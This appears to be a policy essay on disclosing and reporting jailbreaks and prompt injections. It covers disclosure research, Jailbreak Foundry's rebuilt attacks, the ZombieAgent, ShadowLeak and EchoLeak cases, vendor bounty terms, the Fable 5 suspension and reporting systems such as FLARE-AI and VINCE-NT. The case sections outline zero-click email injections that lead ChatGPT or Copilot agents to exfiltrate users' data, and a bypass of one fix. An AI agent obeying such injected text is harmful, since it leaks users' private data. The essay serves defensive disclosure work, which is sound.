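There is some evidence for both disclosing and withholding details of software flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average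 before disclosure, and their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times afterwards.

So disclosure speeds up repairs, but it can also bring in many more attackers, and keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop the people who have already found it. Neither study separates the effect of announcing a flaw from that of releasing code that exploits it. The equivalent distinction for prompt injection is between describing an attack and printing the payload, so the studies can't settle whether authors should print payloads.

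The pressure on companies probably carries over to AI. If developers respond to outside pressure, as AI Frontiers suggests, the prospect of publication should make them act faster. A developer that hosts its own model can also respond without waiting for users to install anything, which shortens the dangerous period after disclosure.

The comparison with software security holds less well for repairs, because a patch usually closes the specific flaw it was written for, while a classifier trained on one jailbreak may miss a reworded version. Culp's compromise is also weaker for attacks made of text, because turning a warning into an exploit takes much less work.

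### Rebuilding attacks from papers

AI agents have further shortened the time it takes to turn a published description into a working attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn published descriptions of 30 jailbreaks into runnable tests, which on average succeeded about as often as the originals. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks. For the other eight, they had only the text of the original papers, and the rebuilt versions' success rates averaged about 4.5 percentage points below the published ones.

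This finding mainly concerns withholding code, so it doesn't prove that withholding is pointless in general. Fang and colleagues had the agents copy prompt templates word for word from the papers, so many of the papers must have printed them. Nobody has shown that an agent could do as well with a paper like *ADVERSA*, which names a general approach but leaves out the wording.

In a smaller comparison, Fang and colleagues built five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The gain was about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and nearly 49 for one of the most complicated. The code mostly supplied small settings that the papers had left out, rather than new ideas. These five weren't a random sample, so the average may not apply to other attacks.

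An author who prints the templates and the full procedure but keeps the code private withholds very little, especially if the attack is simple, because an agent can write the missing program in about half an hour. To make an attacker do real work, the author also has to leave out the templates and some of the structure. This hurts science, because other researchers then can't check the result without asking for the material.

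Withheld prompts may also lose their value quickly. When Fang and colleagues ran the rebuilt attacks on ten models, one attack that always worked on one model never worked on another. A prompt withheld for a year may not work on the models people are using by then, and keeping it secret would then only slow research. Authors should retest withheld prompts on current models and release those that no longer work on any important one.

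Defenders also benefit from the rebuilt attacks. A developer can test a new model against all 30, instead of the two or three its staff had time to program, and find weaknesses before customers do. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices, but they have made its code public.

### Deciding case by case

Withholding works best for a new flaw in a hosted system that the developer can repair, because the secrecy is temporary. Until the repair, the author can withhold everything that would help an attacker, including where to plant the text. Afterwards, she can publish the attack's mechanism and structure. She can add the payload if reworded versions also fail against the repaired system and the attack doesn't work on other companies' models.

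A new attack with no known fix on the way is a harder case. Operators still need to know its consequence, its class and usually its mechanism, so the author should publish those. The template should go only to the developers and to testers who can show why they need it. Critics will rightly object that they can't verify the result, which is a good reason to let an outsider check it. If the mechanism is so simple that naming it gives away the attack, the author may have to publish only the consequence and the class for a while.

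Withholding a widely known prompt protects almost nobody. CNAS (2026), a think tank, gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that users could add to almost any request. That jailbreak has since appeared in research papers and news articles, so an author who needs to discuss it can cite one of those. Authors should be more careful with new information about old prompts. For example, a list showing which of a thousand public jailbreaks still work on current models would save attackers a lot of testing.

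For open-weight models, jailbreaks and injections need different treatment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* explains that anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. A jailbreak for an open-weight model therefore gives attackers little, unless the jailbreak also works on hosted models.

An attacker using prompt injection targets somebody else's agent and can't change that agent's copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair every copy either, so a published injection could stay useful for years. Gray Swan's decision to release 95 attacks that worked only on Qwen protected users of the closed models but left people whose agents run on Qwen at risk.

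Withholding an attack prompt helps only if the attack is hard to find. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that injections compromised one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker who can usually take over an agent within 15 tries has little need for a published prompt. Removing the agent's access to private data would protect the company running it better than withholding the prompt would.

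## Reporting a finding to those who can fix it

A company can cut its own agent off from private data, but only the developers of ChatGPT and Gemini can fix flaws in those products, so anyone who finds one has to report it to them. The usual way to do this is coordinated disclosure, which was developed for ordinary software and suits some attacks on language models much better than others.

### From discovery to publication

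Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported a ChatGPT flaw called ZombieAgent to OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, about four months after the report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, an attacker could send a ChatGPT user an email that stole data from services the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. The user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with their mail.

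Before reporting a flaw, the finder has to prove that it exists, and should do little more. For an injection, she can attack her own account, filled with invented data, and stop as soon as any of the data has leaked. Breaking into a stranger's inbox would prove nothing more and would make her an intruder. Some further effects are worth testing, again between her own accounts, because they change how quickly the developer should act. Babo, for example, showed that an attacker could keep collecting a victim's later conversations and spread the attack to new targets.

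The private report is one of the few documents that should contain the exact payload, because the developer needs it to confirm a fix. The rest can follow the *Vulnerability Reporting Form* from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. The form has fields for the product and version, a technical description with a proof of concept if possible, the conditions an attack needs, what the attacker gains, and the tools or techniques involved.

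AI developers need more than this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that people reach the same model in many ways. Claude, for instance, is available on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products, and it has several versions and modes. To repair a flaw, the developer needs to know which of these the finder used, and where she was, because local law may matter. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A finder should supply these details anyway, along with how many times she tried the attack and how many times it worked.

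The developer then triages the report, which means reproducing the flaw, judging its severity and deciding who should repair it. A developer can acknowledge a report quickly without triaging it, as Preamble learned from its 2022 report to OpenAI. The finder should ask for the result of the developer's own test, a severity rating with reasons (on a published scale, if the developer has one) and a date for the repair.

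The two sides also agree on an embargo, a period during which both keep the flaw secret. It needs an end date, because a developer that can postpone publication forever has less reason to hurry. ZombieAgent took roughly three months to fix, close to the upper end of the 45 to 90 days that one leading security conference has treated as reasonable. If criminals start using the flaw before the embargo ends, the developer should warn users early, because silence would then mainly protect the criminals, and tell users how to protect themselves, for example by disconnecting their mail.

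ZombieAgent also shows why somebody has to retest the repair. Radware had earlier reported ShadowLeak, a flaw that let one malicious email extract data from the Gmail inbox of a person using ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. OpenAI restricted the route the data had taken out, and Babo later found a way around the restriction. Replaying the original ShadowLeak email would have made the repair look complete. A better retest looks for other ways to produce the same consequence. The person who found the flaw is well placed to do this, because she probably considered several ways before choosing one.

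Publication is the last step. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs its own coordination service, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the vendor and the finder publish at the same time. After publication, users of a hosted product such as ChatGPT have no update to install, but they can check whether they lost data before the flaw was fixed. People who build similar agents can look for the same weakness.

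Infosecurity Magazine's article on ZombieAgent explains the method step by step. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before the article appeared, so the risk to ChatGPT users was lower. But explaining how an attacker got round one fix also gives others a starting point for getting round the next, and other companies' agents may have had the same gap. For most readers, it would have been enough to describe the consequence and the type of restriction that failed.

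Injection flaws can also be listed in the catalogue that the software industry uses for ordinary flaws. Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract company data from the assistant by sending a single email, without the user clicking anything. It was listed as CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each flaw one identifier so that people know they are discussing the same one. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so administrators had no patch to apply, but they could still look up the number and ask Microsoft about it. The number identifies the weakness in the product, so it covers any email that exploits it, however the attacker words the email.

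### Whether an injection is a flaw at all

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, security researcher Michael Bargury rejects the idea that responsible people don't discuss injections in public, which vendors imply when they ask researchers to report them privately. He argues that the vendor can block the reported prompt, but another will turn up, often on the same day. Users are then as exposed as before but believe the problem is solved. Announcing a fix hides what they most need to know, which is that an attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user.

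Bargury sees a successful injection as a demonstration of a design choice. Every vendor decides how much power to give its agent and how much risk to accept in return, and its users live with the result. The trade-off is very different for an agent that operates a whole computer than for an assistant that browses the web under restrictions. On this view, private reporting withholds the vivid examples of what might go wrong that organisations need to judge the trade-off. It also hides the danger from the public, and no one can expect a vendor to hold back a powerful feature for safety's sake if the public never sees the danger.

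Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. A general-purpose operating system can always run harmful programs, so researchers don't send each new virus privately to Microsoft or Apple and wait for a fix. They share it as soon as possible so that everyone can defend against it, and they don't consider malware "fixed" once one sample is on a blocklist. Bargury reserves private disclosure for problems in an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have taken a risk without realising it. He also accepts that disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the flaw.

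He is right that blocking one wording achieves little, as the tests of adaptive attackers showed. The comparison with malware is weaker. As he says, researchers usually publish the malware's hash, but the hash of an injection is nearly useless because it misses any reworded copy. To share an injection in a form that helps people build detectors, a researcher has to share its text, which is the attack itself. A closed exchange between security companies would offer much of the same benefit without giving the text to everyone.

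ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent also involved specific flaws that OpenAI could fix. OpenAI's first restriction applied whatever the email said, so it was a change to the architecture in Bargury's sense. It was incomplete, but a second private report let OpenAI fix the gap before Radware described it. Bargury would presumably have reported these flaws privately too. His objection therefore applies only where the vendor can do no more than train or filter against particular wording.

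Warning the public helps less with jailbreaks than with prompt injection. Someone who learns that a mail assistant is vulnerable can disconnect it. The people endangered by a jailbreak for weapons instructions may never have used the model, so they have no setting to change. The developer can often block the jailbreak for a while. Anthropic says the classifier it trained after the Amazon report blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and AI Frontiers points to methods that can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. A new version may get through later, but a delay is worth having when the harm could be irreversible.

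Whether a finder should delay publication usually depends on what the developer could change. If the developer could remove a permission, close a route, add a rule in code or block a dangerous jailbreak with a classifier, she should report privately and wait. If the developer can only ban her wording, and the agent's powers are already well known, a long embargo protects almost nobody. She can send the developer the payload and soon afterwards publish what the attack does, with a recording of the agent emailing out an invented customer file. That gives Bargury his vivid example without revealing the attack, provided the payload isn't legible on screen.

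### Which vendors accept reports

A private report is useful only if someone receives it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Its headline percentages have very different denominators.

| Finding | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 36% | 96 of 264 vendors |
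| Policy mentions AI flaws | 18% | 48 of 264 vendors |
| Prompt injection is in scope | 71% | 10 of the 14 policies that mention it |
| Jailbreaking is in scope | 27% | 3 of the 11 policies that mention it |

Only ten of the 264 AI vendors (under 4%) state that they welcome reports of prompt injection, so these figures don't show that most vendors do. Three (about 1%) state that they accept jailbreaks. The gap between 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks is also based on few policies. If three more vendors had accepted jailbreaks, the 27% would have been 55%.

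A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy, but it has patched a flaw in which an injection let an attacker run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that run reporting programmes for other companies, have added AI categories to their forms. Only seven vendors with a policy refused AI reports outright. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 68% of data science platforms, compared with 8% of companies that provide models, so a finder will probably have more trouble reporting a flaw in an application than in the model underneath it.

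The wording of a report can affect whether it qualifies. Every policy that mentioned access to other people's data, or unauthorised actions, accepted reports about them, but vendors were less consistent about flaws that their policies described by technique. Almost any security team will therefore see it as its job to handle a report that a stranger can read customers' orders, but it may argue about definitions if the report says only that the finder has found a prompt injection.

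Vendors that mention AI also tend to have better policies in general. About 65% of them commit to a response time, compared with 31% of other vendors. Of the 33 programmes that published what they pay for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Companies give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google says, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI says problems with a model aren't separate flaws it can fix directly. Meta excludes results that researchers can't reproduce consistently.

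Google's first reason makes sense for a security bounty, which exists to stop one person from harming another through the product. A user who gets a chatbot to swear has harmed nobody, but instructions for a weapon can hurt people outside the session. The reason therefore justifies sending such reports to a different team, but it doesn't justify having no team to receive them. Google's second reason shows only that a repair won't be perfect, which is also true of many repairs security teams make.

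Google does offer reporting tools inside its products, and says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, tried these tools for their August 2026 article in AI Frontiers. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" produced no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting unlawful content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Both tools are inadequate for reporting a universal jailbreak, because such a report is mostly about the method and neither tool had a place to describe it.

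### Confidentiality agreements and bounties

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he used that address to report a universal jailbreak in October 2025. His report included redacted evidence that the model had explained step by step how to build a chemical weapon.

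The two companies that do have a route attach heavy conditions to it. Both run bounty programs that pay for successful reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's program, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks in systems with the company's stricter safeguards, and one stated purpose is to provide a central, legitimate channel for reports.

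Developers have good reason to want confidentiality, mainly because somebody may use a working jailbreak to cause serious harm if a researcher publishes it before the repair. Some material should arguably stay secret after the repair too. Instructions that a model gave for making a weapon remain dangerous once the jailbreak stops working, and the same jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model.

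That last possibility is also an excellent reason to tell the competitor, but these agreements don't clearly allow it. The developers' reasons also don't justify hiding the bare fact that a model had a universal jailbreak and that its developer took six weeks to block it. An agreement could keep the prompts and dangerous answers secret forever while letting the researcher publish the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want roughly this, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

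They also object to companies grading their own failures, often by criteria that the researcher can't see. A developer may prefer a low rating because it likes to advertise how well its model resisted outside testing. Gleave's organisation tests models for many of these companies before release, yet he writes that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. These accounts come from one side. No public data shows how often developers' ratings are too low, and nobody can find out while the criteria are secret.

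Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering, because an acknowledged report could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite a 2024 legal argument that this incentive exists, but no case in which a company ignored a report because of it. Companies might also fail to answer because they have too few staff to handle reports.

Confidentiality agreements can also drive researchers away from the reporting system they are meant to protect. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay. After OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one qualified reader on the forum Hacker News wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". People who object to the terms may not take part, or may post their jailbreaks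 on social media. Anthropic has warned that some may sell them if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

Developers could adopt several of the proposed remedies at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for narrower agreements, published grading criteria with an appeal to an independent expert, and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies. They also want year-round programmes instead of one- or two-month contests on a single product.

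### The Fable 5 suspension

If a jailbreak report reaches a government before anyone has agreed how serious it is, the result can be that a developer suspends its models for all users, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On the same day it gave selected partners Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models.

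The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which in one case got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied but disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic describing the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Anthropic then tested other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, although the published account is Anthropic's own. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

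Anthropic doesn't explain how the report reached the government or whether its own staff saw it first. Ordinary coordinated disclosure rarely allows for a recipient that can take the product off the market. Officials have good reason to want early notice of a jailbreak that could help an attacker damage a power grid, but they need a way to recognise one. A finder can help by testing the same requests on older models and including the results in the report. In this case, officials would probably have learned from that comparison much of what Anthropic's tests later showed.

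After the suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit to the programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. They may also publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. A finder should propose a publication date in her first message so that this coordination doesn't delay publication indefinitely.

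These terms are much closer to traditional coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic's adoption of them shows that a leading developer can accept them. Anthropic hasn't extended them to jailbreaks that produce help with biological or chemical weapons. Those jailbreaks may need more secrecy about prompts and answers, but a researcher could still have the right to warn another developer.

### One report for every affected company

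An attack that works on one model may work on several others, and the finder then has to report it separately for each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to handle this. It would check who the finder is, grade the jailbreak using a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under the same limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay her from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

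The statistics might be the most valuable part, because no outsider can compile them now. The clearinghouse would also hold the world's most dangerous working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would need excellent security and some protection from the companies that pay for it. An existing organisation with decades of practice might run it more safely than a new one.

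CERT/CC has that experience, and a new tool called FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) now connects AI reports to it. Longpre and colleagues built the tool after finding that the 12 existing reporting systems were barely compatible. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know about existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

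FLARE-AI first classifies the problem, then shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The reporter receives a file that other organisations' software can read, and a list of developers, coordinators and databases that the flaw seems to concern. She can choose among them or download the file and send it herself. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the July launch announcement, estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more.

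Developers and CERT/CC can use a payload to repair the flaw. A public incident database can't, and it may publish what it receives, so the reporter should send it only a description, after the repair.

At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The plan is to send reports to CERT/CC as well, through VINCE, its online system for coordinating cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a process in which specialists at CERT/CC and a related AI security team review each report. If it merits action, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies and can issue a CVE number and a public notice. They can also look for the same weakness in products the finder never tested, which is hard for one person to do.

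On 17 September 2026, CISA, which sponsored VINCE, launched VINCE-NT, a platform it hosts and manages itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) lists improvements such as better triage and built-in tools for working on cases together. CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT and leave inactive ones in the old system. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to submit it through VINCE-NT. CERT/CC still accepts reports itself and keeps the older portal open.

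Finders therefore now have two systems to choose from instead of one. Carnegie Mellon describes FLARE-AI as connecting to the older VINCE, so a reporter shouldn't assume that a FLARE-AI submission also reaches CISA. VINCE-NT may not suit every finding either. According to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026), CISA designed it for flaws that may receive a CVE number. ZombieAgent would fit, as EchoLeak did, but an ordinary jailbreak might not.

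The US government's Gold Eagle programme is a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, including those that AI tools find, and the distribution of patches. Jailbreaks of AI models aren't its main focus. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought that the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

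### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means breaking its terms of use, because the researcher has to ask for things that the terms forbid. She risks losing her account and may worry about a lawsuit. Many disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI and in 18% of the other 120. About 54 vendors, a fifth of those in the study, offer one.

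A safe harbour may also not cover the research that needs it. Under its main bounty policy on HackerOne, Anthropic presumes good faith in people who follow the rules, though it keeps the final say. The policy excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic asks people who find one to email the details to a separate address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to go is therefore too sweeping, at least for Anthropic. Still, an invitation to send an email protects researchers less than a written promise that covers the test itself.

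*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a call by 34 authors, including lawyers and security specialists, for a common standard of protection for researchers. In return, supporters of this approach ask researchers to avoid harming real users, respect privacy, and give the company time to act before publishing. These terms are sensible, and a company that adopted them for jailbreaks would give up little except the ability to threaten researchers who are helping it.

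A company can waive only its own rights. A researcher who tests ChatGPT with a connected Gmail account is also using Google's service, and OpenAI can't give permission on Google's behalf. A company also can't promise that a prosecutor won't pursue her. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess in many countries even for someone who only wants to report it. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only one gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities without accepting the files.

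Before testing, a researcher should read the current policy, save a dated copy and ask in writing about anything unclear. A record of what she did and when she stopped will help show good faith afterwards. Reporting under a pseudonym offers some further protection. CERT/CC accepts pseudonyms but shares contact details with vendors unless the reporter tells it not to.

### Choosing a channel

The table lists the main options described above, based on the latest terms from the companies, CERT/CC, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Bounties open and close, and companies revise their rules without much notice, so a finder should check the current terms before sending anything.

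| Finding | Channel | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| An injection that leaks data from ChatGPT | OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd | This is the route Babo used for ZombieAgent |
| A cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's HackerOne programme from mid-2026 | Open to anyone, with no non-disclosure agreement and no payment |
| A universal jailbreak of Claude for weapons help | Anthropic's safety bounty | Application, non-disclosure agreement and possible payment |
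| Another jailbreak of Claude | The email address in Anthropic's main bounty policy | Outside the scope of that bounty |
| A jailbreak of Gemini | Reporting tools inside Google's products | No field for the method and no promise of action |
| A jailbreak of SpaceXAI's Grok | The company's safety email address | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |
| A flaw in several companies' products | CERT/CC, directly or with a FLARE-AI report | Possible coordination and a CVE number |
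| A flaw on which CISA should act | VINCE-NT | The only route to CISA since 17 November 2026 |

A small vendor with no channel for receiving reports can use an outside coordinator. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published a guide to running disclosure programmes. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the guide explains how a company can use a coordinator alongside its own programme or in place of one. The shop with the review-reading assistant could do this without hiring a security team. It would still need to publish an address where customers could report problems, such as the assistant emailing a stranger.
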